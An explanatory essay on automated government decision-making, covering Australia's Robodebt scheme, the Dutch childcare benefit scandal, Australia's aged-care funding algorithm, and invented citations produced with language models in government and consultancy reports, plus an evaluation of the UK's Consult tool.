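Amsterdam's officials looked for their model's mistakes and stopped the pilot within months, but the Australian and Dutch governments kept using their systems for years. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which claimed debts from people who had received benefits, ran from 2015 until late 2019. In the Netherlands, the tax authorities introduced a risk model in 2013 that helped them accuse tens of thousands of parents of cheating on childcare benefit.

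The Australian government set up a royal commission into Robodebt in August 2022, with a budget of about A$30 million (APRA, *Robodebt Royal Commission*, 2024). Royal commissions can compel people to give evidence. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 government documents (Tasmanian Times, *Report*, 2023). She still lacked direct evidence on many points and had to reconstruct what happened from emails and briefings.

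An inquiry like this can show how a mistake got through and who allowed it, but not how often automated schemes fail, because governments hold inquiries into schemes that have already gone wrong.

### A false debt from a correct total

The department that ran Robodebt used it to look for people who had earned more than they declared while on benefits. The department knew from tax records what each person had earned in a year. But benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight, so the department divided the year's total by 26. Officials called this income averaging.

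Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year and then loses her job. She claims benefits for the second half and truthfully reports no income.

| | First 13 fortnights, in work | Last 13 fortnights, on benefits | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she earned | A$2,000 each | A$0 | A$26,000 |
| What she had to declare | Nothing, as she was not claiming | A$0 | A$0 |
| What averaging assumed she earned | A$1,000 each | A$1,000 each | A$26,000 |

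She now appears to have hidden A$1,000 of income a fortnight, or A$13,000 in all. Suppose, using simplified figures rather than the real rates, that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150. An income of A$1,000 would cut her benefit by A$425, so over 13 fortnights she would seem to owe A$5,525 of the A$6,500 she received, when in fact she owes nothing.

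An auditor who checked the data and the arithmetic would find no mistake. The tax record is correct, and A$26,000 divided by 26 is A$1,000. The error is the assumption that the recipient earned the same amount every fortnight.

That assumption does no harm to someone who earns a steady wage all year. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Commission, explained in Austaxpolicy that it is unlikely to hold for people who don't work standard full-time hours. Students are particularly at risk, because the academic year and the tax year don't line up.

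Averaging can also miss a real overpayment. Under the same simplified rules, a man who is on benefits all year and earns A$300 every other fortnight should lose A$75 of his benefit in each of those 13 fortnights. His average is A$150 a fortnight, so the calculation shows no overpayment.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) concluded that income averaging, as the department used it, was inaccurate and broke the income rules in the Social Security Act 1991. Even if an averaged debt happened to match what somebody owed, the department had no lawful basis for it. A better model could not have fixed that, because somebody had to read the Act or ask a recipient when she had lost her job.

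### Leaving the recipient to disprove it

A government that claims a debt would normally have to show that the debt exists. The department's evidence was a yearly income total, which did not show what a person had earned in any particular fortnight. The department wrote to recipients about the mismatch with the income they had reported, and if they did not supply better figures, it could use the fortnightly average.

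In iTnews' *Automated NDIS assessments to stay but with "human element"*, Bill Shorten, who became minister for government services after the scheme ended, said Robodebt relied on a single fact, the difference between the income people had declared and their average income according to the tax office. Once the department treated that difference as a debt, recipients had to prove that they did not owe it.

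Proving it could be hard because the scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so the woman might need payslips that were five or more years old, from an employer that no longer existed. According to *Robodebt*, an account by the Australian Greens, a political party, the department issued 20,000 debt notices a week at the peak in 2017 without explaining how it had calculated the debts. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that disability, disadvantage or distress prevented some people from answering the letters. The department also passed some debts to private collectors, who had an incentive to mention the department's enforcement powers. If a person did not reply, the department still used the average, even though the person might have moved house, been ill or not understood the letter.

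Some recipients had a "vulnerability indicator" on their file, which was supposed to exclude them from the scheme or get them more help. These indicators often expired automatically, whether or not the person was still vulnerable, and the person then went through the scheme like anybody else. The Commission recommended ending automatic expiry and keeping each indicator until the recipient or new evidence confirmed that the problem was over.

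Ministers made it harder for people to object to their debts. In December 2016 Alan Tudge, then minister for human services, told people on national television that they would have to repay their debts and "may end up in prison". This gave people who doubted a debt but could not find their old payslips good reason to pay it.

According to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the Commission called the removal of "the human element" a key factor in the harm. Whether an employee would have prevented that harm depended on her role. If she had only checked the calculation, she would have found it correct and approved it, but phoning the woman or asking the woman's employer for the payslips would have revealed the mistake in a few minutes. An employee whose managers had told her to accept the average could have corrected the mistake only by breaking her instructions.

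### Who could have stopped it

Lawyers were in the best position to stop Robodebt, because the legal problem was the same in every case. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme examined how people set aside concerns about its legality while designing the scheme and taking it to Cabinet as a budget measure. The Commission recommended that every new policy proposal include a statement on whether it needs a change in the law, and that ministers receive any legal advice on that question with the proposal.

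She also wanted agencies to stop leaving legal advice in draft. The social services department would have to finish a draft, or record its reasons for not doing so, within three months. An official who has only a draft can say that the lawyers never reached a conclusion.

Front-line staff were the most likely to hear from recipients that a debt made no sense. Anthony Albanese's government said in Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* that ministers had ignored or dismissed concerns raised repeatedly by victims, public servants, community organisations and legal experts. Albanese's party had defeated the government that ran Robodebt, so its statements about ministers need some caution. But the Commission's recommendations are consistent with its account. They call for genuine consultation with front-line staff on new programmes, and for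 managers to review and respond to what staff report.

Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard appeals against benefit decisions, found the fault. Community Legal Centres Australia reports that the tribunal's first tier rejected income averaging in numerous cases, yet the scheme carried on. A ruling could cancel one person's debt while the department sent thousands of new notices by the same method. The Commission recommended that the agency identify rulings with significant legal consequences and bring them to senior officials' attention, and that the tribunal's successor publish them. If lawyers and journalists had been able to read the early rulings, they could have seen that the tribunal was rejecting the method itself.

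The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the federal government, and the information commissioner did not stop Robodebt either. Holmes wanted department heads to be legally required to do their best to help the Ombudsman's investigations, and the Ombudsman to have the same power to get information as the auditor-general. A watchdog that depends on the agency it is investigating for documents has the same difficulty as the sub-postmasters in the Horizon cases, who could not get the evidence of faults.

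The department stopped raising debts based solely on averaging in November 2019, around the time the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful. The next year, the government settled a class action and cancelled every debt based wholly or partly on averaging.

The Commission did not leave the blame with junior staff, who would be expected to carry it under Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone. Its report included a sealed chapter that recommended referring individuals for civil and criminal prosecution. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023), Holmes thought the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality had become apparent by the beginning of 2017, but the government attacked its critics and falsely maintained that the system had not changed.

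### Counting the victims

The published numbers differ because they count different things. Departmental records list about 1.15 million reviews, 81% of them after the start of 2017, but one person could have more than one. The Australian Greens say the scheme asserted A$1.7 billion in debts against 453,000 people. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or about A$2,000 each, and quotes Shorten as saying there were 433,000 victims. Albanese gave a figure of more than 500,000.

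These figures probably include some recipients who had been overpaid, but the department could not identify them from averages and was not allowed to use averages as proof. Finding the true error rate would have required fortnightly payslips from a random sample of recipients. The debts were unlawful whatever such a sample showed, so the government could cancel them without knowing the error rate.

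Robodebt also failed to save money. The Greens say its planners expected savings of A$1.5 billion, and cite the Commission's conclusion that it had a net cost of A$565 million.

### The Commission's two recommendations on automation

Most of the Commission's recommendations concern lawyers, budgets and the treatment of recipients. Two deal directly with automated decisions.

Recommendation 17.1 is that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in its services. Where an agency automates decisions, it should give the people affected a clear way to seek review, state on its website that it uses automation, and explain there in plain language how the process works. It should also make its business rules and algorithms available so that independent experts can examine them.

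Recommendation 17.2 is that the government consider creating a body, or expanding an existing one, to monitor and audit automated decisions. The body would look at technical aspects, fairness, bias and how easily people can use the system.

Publishing the rules would probably have done most to prevent Robodebt. Someone like Whiteford could have spotted the flaw from one sentence saying that the department divided yearly income by 26. A right to review would have added less, since recipients could already appeal and the appeals did not end the scheme. Robodebt's central fault was that it broke the law, and the audit body's list of subjects leaves out whether a system is lawful, though the recommendations on legal advice partly fill that gap. Neither recommendation requires that an official be able to change the result.

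In November 2023, the government accepted all 56 recommendations, at least in principle. Other sources count 57 because they include a closing comment on Cabinet secrecy, which the government rejected. It committed to developing a comprehensive framework for automated decisions, but iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported at the time only that the government would consider drafting a legal framework and setting up an agency to audit automated decisions.

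### Dutch officials who did not know the reason

Robodebt at first largely left people out of the process. The Dutch tax authorities, who also pay childcare benefit, required an official to review flagged cases by hand, but this did not protect parents.

The system scored applications for the risk that they were incorrect or fraudulent. According to Amnesty International's report *Xenophobic Machines*, it used nationality as a risk factor and gave higher scores to applicants who were not Dutch nationals. Officials suspended the benefits of parents whom the system selected, subjected them to hostile investigations and harshly recovered past payments. Some families fell into debt or lost their homes. For years the authorities gave parents no answer when they asked what they had done wrong.

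When the Dutch system flagged a family as high risk, the official who had to review the case had no information about why the score was high and could not find out whether there was a good reason for it. If the reason was nationality, no document in the file could have countered it. British officials who review Universal Credit advances, by contrast, don't see a score and aren't told that a model chose the file.

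A reviewer who knew about the nationality factor could have seen that this part of the score was not evidence about the claim, but might still have accepted the score. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, recruiters and bankers could see a system mark people down for being women, and they resisted it no more than they resisted a fair system. According to Amnesty, Dutch officials also had a reason to confirm suspicions, because the authorities needed to show that the system was efficient and so had an incentive to recover as much money as possible.

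The system also learned from its results, which could make its bias worse. Suppose that 5% of claims from Dutch parents and 5% from non-Dutch parents contain a mistake, and the system sends 100 Dutch and 200 non-Dutch families to investigators. They find 5 mistakes in the first group and 10 in the second. A system that learns from the number of mistakes will rate non-Dutch parents as twice as risky and select even more of them. One that learns from the share of investigated claims with mistakes will rate both groups the same. But if officials are quicker to confirm suspicions about foreigners, that share will be higher for non-Dutch parents, and the system will rate them as riskier because of the officials' prejudice.

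Amnesty campaigns for a ban on using nationality and ethnicity to score people's risk of crime or fraud, so it has a position to defend. But the official findings were severe too. A committee of the Dutch parliament questioned ministers and officials in 2020 and called its report *Ongekend onrecht*, or "unprecedented injustice". It blamed the tax authorities, the lawmakers who wrote harsh rules and the courts that upheld them. The government resigned in January 2021. As in Australia, the model was only part of the failure. Even when an official found a real but trivial mistake in a parent's paperwork, the rules could turn it into a ruinous bill.

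### An assessor who cannot change the result

Since November 2025, Australia has used an automated tool to decide how much help older people get to stay in their own homes. An assessor interviews the person and enters answers about their physical, mental and social needs in the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm then assigns a funding level, and another sets the person's priority in the queue. The national audit office (ANAO) describes the tool as a rules-based algorithm. According to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks ‘AI’ v ‘algorithm’ rather than answer the question*, the health department said in December 2025 that it was not aware of anyone using AI to assess people. A law that covered only AI could therefore miss both this tool and Robodebt.

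The eight funding levels range from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, according to *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*, an April 2026 analysis in Hindustan Times. A one-level error changes a person's funding by about A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year. The analysis argues that the ideal way to build such a tool is to assess many people, see what care they need and then check whether that care works. There is no public evidence that anyone did this. Instead, experts estimated from the answers how much support a person would need.

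The tool combines 11 smaller tests, each with its own error rate. If each test were wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others, at least one would be wrong for 43% of people (1 − 0.95¹¹). The 43% is not an estimate of how often the tool's result is wrong, because a single wrong test might not change the funding level and some errors would cancel out.

According to SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026), the assessor can use her judgment in the interview and help plan the person's care within the limits the tool sets. But she cannot change the funding level or the priority, even if she thinks it is clinically inappropriate. Unlike the official with 200 fraud flags, who could reject a flag but never looked at the file, she has met the person but has no power to change the result.

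Even the department seems to have been unsure about this. In an internal email from mid-October 2025, released by the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026), an official wrote that assessment delegates decide people's classification levels. Weeks later, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Statement on automated administration actions* (2025) described those decisions for ongoing home support as automated. The department also said that, before the start, it had told assessment organisations when they could override the tool.

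The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, reported on the tool on 26 October 2026. He found that the law gives assessors no authority to replace the tool's decisions and that the department had run the system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* quotes him as saying that the department "did not, and may still not, understand key components" of its own legal framework.

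Anderson also found that the department had not complied with recommendations 17.1 and 17.2. The finding on 17.1 is stronger, because the department could have published its rules itself, and did release information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, though the Ombudsman said it was not yet clear whether experts could use it to reproduce people's results. Recommendation 17.2 was addressed to the whole government, and a single department could hardly have set up a national audit body.

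The department replied that it had run 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023, and that more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman objected that the trials had used earlier versions of the tool under earlier law. Aged Care Guide, a trade website, reports that senators heard the algorithm had never been trialled before its launch. That report and the department's reply can both be true if the department tested the questions but not the final rule that uses the answers to set funding.

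### What complaints can and cannot measure

A Senate inquiry heard that the department had received 834 requests to review the tool's decisions since November 2025, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Aged Care Guide lists some of the outcomes. Reviewers upheld 92 decisions and changed or cancelled 132. People withdrew 215 requests, and reviewers found that another 102 had no legal standing.

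Reviewers changed 59% of the 224 decisions that they either upheld or changed. The figure falls to 24% if withdrawn and invalid requests are included. Neither figure shows how often the tool is wrong for people who didn't request a review. People who think their result is wrong are more likely to ask for a review, which pushes the figure up. But many people don't know how the tool reached its answer and can't tell whether to complain, so they leave no complaint on record. The 834 requests are also very few compared with the 200,000 assessments of the year before.

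The Ombudsman received complaints, including one from a family whose mother had a progressive neurological disease and faced a wait of ten or eleven months. He did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or count how many people got a wrong one, so press reports that call many of the results inappropriate go beyond what he measured. His more urgent finding was that people could not correct a wrong result when they saw one.

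The government has a case against a general override. In the debate on a Senate bill, a speaker quoted by Aged Care Insite said that unlimited discretion for assessors would risk undermining fairness and slowing access to care. This is Huq's argument for consistency, and it has some force. The budget is limited, and two people with the same needs should not get different amounts because one had a generous assessor. But the argument depends on the tool treating equal needs equally, which nobody has shown publicly. If the tool systematically underrates dementia, for example, using it consistently would repeat that error.

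The government chose a narrower remedy, which lets a senior official change the outcome of an assessor's case in exceptional circumstances. The Ombudsman recommended letting assessment delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests, but the department only "noted" this recommendation. Whether the narrower remedy is enough depends on how many cases are wrong. An independent review is now examining how the tool assigns funding and priority.

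### Giving discretion to a computer

Robodebt applied a rule, though the wrong one. A newer question in Australia is whether computers may make decisions that depend on an official's judgment.

In 2022 Australia's parliament gave officials more discretion over whether to cut off a job seeker's payments. The largely automated system that enforced job seekers' requirements was not changed, and it went on wrongly stopping payments for over two years, according to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's 2025 report on the case, *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, says that the employment department had developed the new law itself but had not updated its policies and processes to match. The code was lawful when it was written, so tests run before the law changed would have found nothing wrong.

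Drawing on a complaint about a family's visas, the Commonwealth Ombudsman told agencies in *What if the computer is wrong?* that they must be willing to consider that an automated output could be wrong, and to check it when there is a serious question about it.

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support for disabled Australians, has used algorithms for years. In 2023 its computers drafted a "typical support package" from a person's age, disability and level of function. Staff could change the package, and an official had to approve the plan. Shorten pointed to this human involvement when he distinguished the scheme from Robodebt.

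A 2026 bill would change that by letting computers make "evaluative determinations", which its explanatory memorandum defines as exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgment or forming a state of mind. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, wrote in a LinkedIn post quoted by iTnews that ministers could then automate decisions that ordinarily depend on human judgment, and that people would find it harder to get an automated decision reviewed.

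The definition addresses a legal difficulty. If a statute says that an official must be "satisfied" that support is reasonable, a program's decision may be invalid, because a program cannot be satisfied of anything. The bill would solve this by declaring the program's output to be the judgment, which would make the decision lawful but no better. It would also make Robodebt's kind of fault harder to prove in court, because it is easier for a judge to find that a calculation broke a fixed rule than that an exercise of discretion was wrong.

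### Promises and bills

Three years after the Royal Commission, Australia still had no general law on automated decisions. In January 2026 the Australian information commissioner's office published a review of the websites of 23 agencies authorised to automate decisions. Only four disclosed that they did so, and none published its guidelines or policies. Another nine mentioned automation without confirming that they used it. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many decisions Australian agencies automate or how many of those decisions are wrong.

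In July 2026, more than two and a half years after accepting the Commission's recommendations, the government gave the attorney-general the job of developing a framework for federal agencies. On 7 September, Kate Chaney, an independent MP from Western Australia, introduced her own bill. According to her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), it would require agencies to say where they use automation, give people a fast right to review, and make human oversight and override mandatory for high-risk decisions. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports that the bill would carry out recommendations 17.1 and 17.2, though its override requirement goes further than either.

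In November, a Senate committee on the home care programme called for an immediate change in the law to let people override the tool at the point of assessment, according to *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, HeadTopics' summary of a report by the broadcaster ABC. *NDIS reforms set to become law, but advocates say cuts will cause harm* (SBS News, 2026) covers the disability bill.

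| Measure | Latest reported position | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Senate bill to let people override the aged care tool | Through the Senate, but not the lower house, by July 2026 | iTnews |
| Review of aged care results in exceptional circumstances | Due to start in January 2027 | EconoTimes |
| Independent review of the aged care algorithms | Report due in the first half of 2027 | EconoTimes |
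| Senate inquiry into home care | Interim report in November 2026, inquiry extended by a year | HeadTopics |
| Bill to automate discretionary disability decisions | On 17 August 2026, likely to pass the Senate that week | SBS News |
| Government framework for automated decisions | In development since July 2026 | iTnews |
| Chaney's bill | Before parliament since 7 September 2026 | Kate Chaney |

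Chaney says that more than 80% of the people she surveyed were uncomfortable with the government using automated systems to make decisions about them. People who answer a politician's survey on a subject are probably more worried about it than most, so the figure is weak evidence of national opinion. Her better argument is that the government offered a limited remedy only after older people had complained, the Ombudsman had investigated and senators had rebelled, and that the remedy covers only aged care.

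Her bill alone would not make the override useful. The Dutch officials could in principle have cleared a family, but they did not know why the system had flagged it. Australian assessors with a power of override would be better placed, because they interview the people they assess. They would still need to see which answers had produced the funding level, and to know that their managers would not hold frequent overrides against them.

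## Language models that summarise, draft and advise

Officials also use models to make policy, before they decide any individual case. A policy team may ask a language model to summarise research, sort public comments, or draft a policy document. A mistake in such a text can affect everyone the policy covers.

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. Its text usually reads smoothly whether or not it is true, so a reviewer cannot spot false claims from the style. It also mixes true details with false ones, so a reference may name a real researcher and a real journal but cite an article that nobody wrote. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni says in *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.’s MAHA report* (Tuquero, 2025) that models often make something up if they find no exact match, especially when the user wants support for a specific point. A reviewer who wants to be sure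 has to look up every reference, which can take as long as doing the research herself.

### Invented footnotes in an Australian review

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the system that had wrongly stopped job seekers' payments. The report was dated July 2025 and cost A$440,000. In August a journalist sent the department a list of mistakes that a welfare academic had noticed. According to letters released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), the list included two nonexistent books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, an apparently nonexistent article attributed to Carolyn Adams, and a real article by Terry Carney cited under the wrong title. The journalist added that Deloitte had used Carney's work to justify a principle of software design, although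 Carney was arguing against excessive conditions on welfare.

In a letter released by the Department of Finance (2025), Deloitte wrote that it had trained its staff to review AI output against source materials, and that their review had corrected some errors but missed others. Staff had used language models at the end of the project for what the firm called "publishing related tasks". They gave a model the full list of sources and the draft footnotes, and asked it to complete the footnotes in the right style.

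The letter does not explain why the reviewers missed the errors. Perhaps they thought their task was to check formatting, such as commas and italics, and so saw no reason to find out whether a cited book existed.

The other task was to shorten a summary of Deanna Amato's Federal Court case against the government over Robodebt. The model received a summary instead of the judgment, so it had few, if any, of the judge's own words to draw on. Deloitte later admitted that this passage contained errors. *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025) reported that the first version of the report included a made-up quotation from a Federal Court judgment. Searching the judgment for the quotation would have shown within a minute that it was made up.

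The department had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to analyse computer code, but did not know that it had also used AI for the footnotes. Deloitte acknowledged that it had broken its own policy on telling clients about AI use. The department demanded that Deloitte repay the final instalment of A$97,587.

Deloitte says the corrections do not affect its findings. This is plausible for the analysis of the code, which did not depend on the footnotes, but less plausible where a reference supported an argument. The firm's chief risk officer oversaw a full review of the report, but the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had to replace the corrected version in February 2026, according to its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

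### The "Make America Healthy Again" report

In May 2025 the US government published a report on chronic illness in children, which health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. promoted as "gold-standard" science. NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don’t Exist* found that seven of its more than 500 sources did not appear to exist. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes was surprised to learn that the report listed her as the first author of one of them.

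The report also misstated real research. It cited a review of antidepressants as evidence that therapy works at least as well as medicine, but the review did not cover therapy. It also cited a study of college students as evidence about children's sleep.

The government has not explained who checked the report before publication. The link for Keyes's supposed study led to an error page, so apparently nobody had checked it. The White House blamed "formatting issues" and referred questions about AI to the health department, which did not answer Tuquero's enquiry. The Washington Post found that some references contained "oaicite", a marker that ChatGPT can leave in its output. This is good evidence that somebody used ChatGPT for the references, but not that ChatGPT wrote the rest of the report.

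According to Gizmodo's *RFK Jr.’s ‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Fake Studies*, NOTUS reporters spent five days going through the report's 522 citations. If the two reporters named on the article each worked seven and a half hours a day, they spent about nine minutes on each citation. A spot check would have been quicker, but a reviewer who picked 20 citations at random would have had only a 24% chance of finding any of the seven invented sources.

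The government soon published a new version with real sources, and Tuquero compared the two. The original had reported that 20% to 25% of adolescents had symptoms of anxiety. The figure in the new source was 21%, so the claim was roughly right even though its reference was invented. The original had also claimed that doctors overprescribe for 25% to 40% of mild asthma cases, but the new version dropped those numbers.

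Finding a source for an already written sentence is also a weak check, because the person searching can stop at the first study that agrees without looking at what the rest of the research shows.

### A court case over seven references

In June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) changed the conditions for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy to require every grantee to teach "body literacy", which it described as an understanding of how a healthy body functions. HHS cited seven articles in support.

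Several organisations sued, and one of their lawyers, Kate Talmor, looked up each article. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) reports that she found two that did not exist and three that had not appeared in the journals HHS named. The real articles that HHS might have meant did not support its claims either. One was about sexually transmitted infections among adults with several partners, but HHS had cited it for a claim about adolescents' decisions.

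Talmor had an interest in finding mistakes, but the judge, Christopher Cooper, accepted her findings. In August he temporarily blocked the new conditions and called such references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". Nobody has proved that HHS used AI, and according to HealthDay's *Community Health Grants Spared For Now* (2026), the department did not answer The Washington Post's request for comment. Cooper also found that HHS had not explained why every programme should teach only abstinence, as quoted in The New Republic's *Judge Tells RFK Jr. to Stop Using Fake AI Studies*.

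Crosscheck argues that the false references appeared where the law demanded evidence that HHS did not have. Congress reserves 75% of the money for programmes that have already proved effective, and HHS acknowledged a "near absence" of body literacy standards in the country. This fits Etzioni's point about asking a model to support a specific claim. An official who knew the subject could have wondered, without looking anything up, how there was so much research on something that hardly anyone taught.

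Similar mistakes have occurred elsewhere. iAfrica's *South Africa Joins Growing List of Governments Embarrassed by AI Hallucinations* describes false references in reports from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, and in a Deloitte report on health care for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador.

| Document | False or incorrect references | Who found them |
|---|---|---|
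| Deloitte's report for Australia, 2025 | More than a dozen deleted | An academic and a journalist |
| "Make America Healthy Again" report, 2025 | 7 of 522 invented | Reporters |
| ENISA threat report, 2025 | 26 of 492 incorrect | University researchers |
| South Africa's draft AI policy, 2026 | At least 6 of 67 invented | A civil rights group and journalists |
| US teenage pregnancy grants, 2026 | 5 of 7 invented or misattributed | A lawyer for the other side |

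In all five cases, outsiders found the errors after publication, when they could check the public references. Nobody outside the government can check a private briefing for a minister in this way. These cases also can't show how often officials use language models without mistakes, because a report with correct references does not make the news.

### Drafting the rules themselves

South Africa's draft policy proposed a national AI commission, an ethics board and a regulatory authority. The government withdrew it in April 2026, during public comment. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, said the most plausible explanation was that staff had included AI-generated references without proper verification. He promised consequences for those responsible for drafting and quality assurance. The ministry therefore had people responsible for checking the document, but it has not explained what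 they checked.

Maruccia (2026) reported the case under the title *A government used AI to write its AI regulations*, but Malatsi's explanation covers only the references, and nobody has shown that a model wrote the proposals. He concluded that people should always oversee the use of AI, but a general promise of oversight adds little when the people assigned to check the document missed the problem.

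Supporters want models to help officials cope with more evidence than they can read. In *Will AI replace policymakers?*, the computer scientist María Pérez-Ortiz cites Redbox, a tool the British government has used, as an example of AI that can produce preliminary text for policy documents. She thinks AI should assist policymakers but never replace them, and should show its evidence so that an expert can check it. In *AI in public policy*, Weal accepts language models for reviewing research, with safeguards and rigorous testing. He wants much more caution when governments use AI to apply policies to vulnerable people.

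MacQuillan, in *Public policymaking*, rejects this compromise. He argues that a language model imitates language without understanding it, so a model that invents something is working as designed. He also argues that AI distracts governments from the causes of social problems, and that the people affected by a policy should help to make it. His argument is strongest against asking a model what the policy should be, and weaker against using one to draft text, provided experts actually compare the draft with the evidence.

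A rule drafted by a model can be worded wrongly even if every source is real, so checking the references would not be enough. Suppose a law gives support to people who are disabled or care for a disabled child, and a model drafts guidance that says "and" instead of "or". The sentence reads just as well, but a lawyer can catch the mistake by inventing four applicants: one who is disabled, one who is a carer, one who is both and one who is neither. Three of them qualify under the law, but only one does under the draft.

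### Sorting the public's answers

The UK government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Civil servants usually read a sample, draw up a list of common themes, then go through every response and note which themes it mentions. The government's Incubator for AI built a tool called Consult to do much of this work.

1. Consult goes through the responses to each question and proposes a list of themes.
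2. The policy team edits the list and approves it.
3. A language model assigns one or more of the themes to each response.
4. Officials see how often each theme appears, and can read the original responses.

Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) tested the third step on DWP's consultation about reforming disability benefits. It measured agreement with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the tool assigns a theme to 100 responses, human coders also assign it to 100, and 75 responses are on both lists. Precision is the share of the tool's choices that the coders also made, 75/100. Recall is the share of the coders' choices that the tool also made, again 75/100. The F1 score combines the two:

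F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.75 / 1.5 = 0.75

If the coders had assigned the theme to 150 responses, with the same 75 in common, recall would have fallen to 0.5 and F1 to 0.6. The score falls both when the tool adds a theme that the coders did not assign and when it misses one that they did. The Incubator calculated a score for each response and averaged them.

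The evaluation involved 125 reviewers. They saw a response together with the themes that Consult had chosen, and could add or remove themes.

| Comparison | Responses | Identical themes | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer with another | 17,000 | 65% | 0.710 |
| Consult with one reviewer | 70,738 | 73% | 0.816 |

The Incubator concluded that Consult was at least as good as a human process, because it agreed with reviewers more than they agreed with each other. But the design favours this result, because the reviewers started from Consult's answers. Suppose Consult chooses themes A and B, one reviewer adds C and another adds D. Each reviewer shares two themes with Consult, for an F1 of 0.8. The reviewers also share two themes with each other, but each has three, so their F1 is 0.67.

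Experiments on automation bias suggest that the reviewers may also have accepted themes they would not have chosen themselves, but nobody knows whether they did. They took a median of 19 seconds per response, and they spent longer on long responses, which suggests that they were reading them.

The result is still some evidence that Consult did not make many obvious mistakes, because both reviewers would have corrected those in the same way and agreed with each other more than with Consult. They did agree with each other slightly more on responses that people sent through a campaign website, where the reviewers' F1 with each other was about 0.48 and Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against them. In a later round with one reviewer per response, Consult scored 0.86. The Incubator found this encouraging but did not explain the jump. Staff may have improved the list of themes between the rounds,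 or the later reviewers may have accepted more of Consult's suggestions.

Reviewers added 19,047 themes and removed 6,498, so Consult missed themes more often than it included wrong ones. These changes had little effect on the rankings, where themes moved by half a place on average and only 4 of the 140 common themes moved by three places. Consult also performed about equally well on responses from disabled and non-disabled people.

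Rankings are less useful for unusual points. Reviewers marked 4.5% of responses, or about 3,200, as making a point that no theme on the list covered. The Incubator found this reassuring, because no common theme seemed to be missing. But the government needs to know if even one solicitor among thousands of respondents notices that the proposal conflicts with another law. People who sort responses by hand can miss such a point too, especially when there are 100,000 responses.

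An evaluation of Consult for the Scottish Government produced similar results, with an F1 of 0.76 and a median review time of 23 seconds. *Consult Evaluation*, Digital Government Hub's summary of that study, lists better detection of missing themes among the improvements the tool needs.

### Checks that fit text

For a report or a policy document, the most reliable check is to trace each claim to its source. This takes several steps:

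1. Divide the text into separate claims, because one sentence may contain several.
2. Find the source for each claim and confirm that it exists.
3. Open the source and find the passage that supports the claim.
4. Compare the details, such as whom the researchers studied, when, and what they measured.
5. Reword or delete any claim that the passage does not support.

The second step would have exposed the invented books in Deloitte's report, but only the fourth would have caught the study of college students. Tracing takes less work if the writer records the supporting passage while drafting, because the reviewer then only has to read it. Another person should do the review, since a writer who has misread a study will probably misread it again.

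A consultation tool needs a different test. Two coders can independently assign themes to a random sample of responses without seeing the tool's answers, so that the agency can fairly compare how well they agree with each other and with the tool. With a sample of 400, the agency could estimate a 73% rate of identical answers to within about four percentage points. At two minutes per response, the coders would need a total of about 27 hours. This test would not show whether the list of themes is any good, so someone also has to read the responses that fit none of them.

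Agencies can also publish the original submissions. For the consultation on cosmetic procedures that Consult analysed, the Scottish Government's *Regulation of non-surgical cosmetic procedures* (2024) lets anyone read the responses whose writers agreed to publication. A charity that thinks the official summary has left out its argument can point to the response. Publishing responses has limits in a consultation on disability benefits, where people may describe their health and not want strangers to read it.

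### What changes as models improve

*The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* (George, 2026) reviews tests of how often models invent references. In a 2023 study, 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated. Another 24% of GPT-4's real references contained substantive errors, so only about 62% of all its references were sound. In a 2025 study, GPT-4o invented roughly one in five references, and did worse on specialised topics than on well-known ones.

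These models are old by the standards of late 2026. Newer ones that can look up a source before citing it probably invent fewer sources, but these studies can't show how many fewer. Officials and consultants also do not always use the newest model. In 2025, the Deloitte tool used for some of the work on the Australian report ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o.

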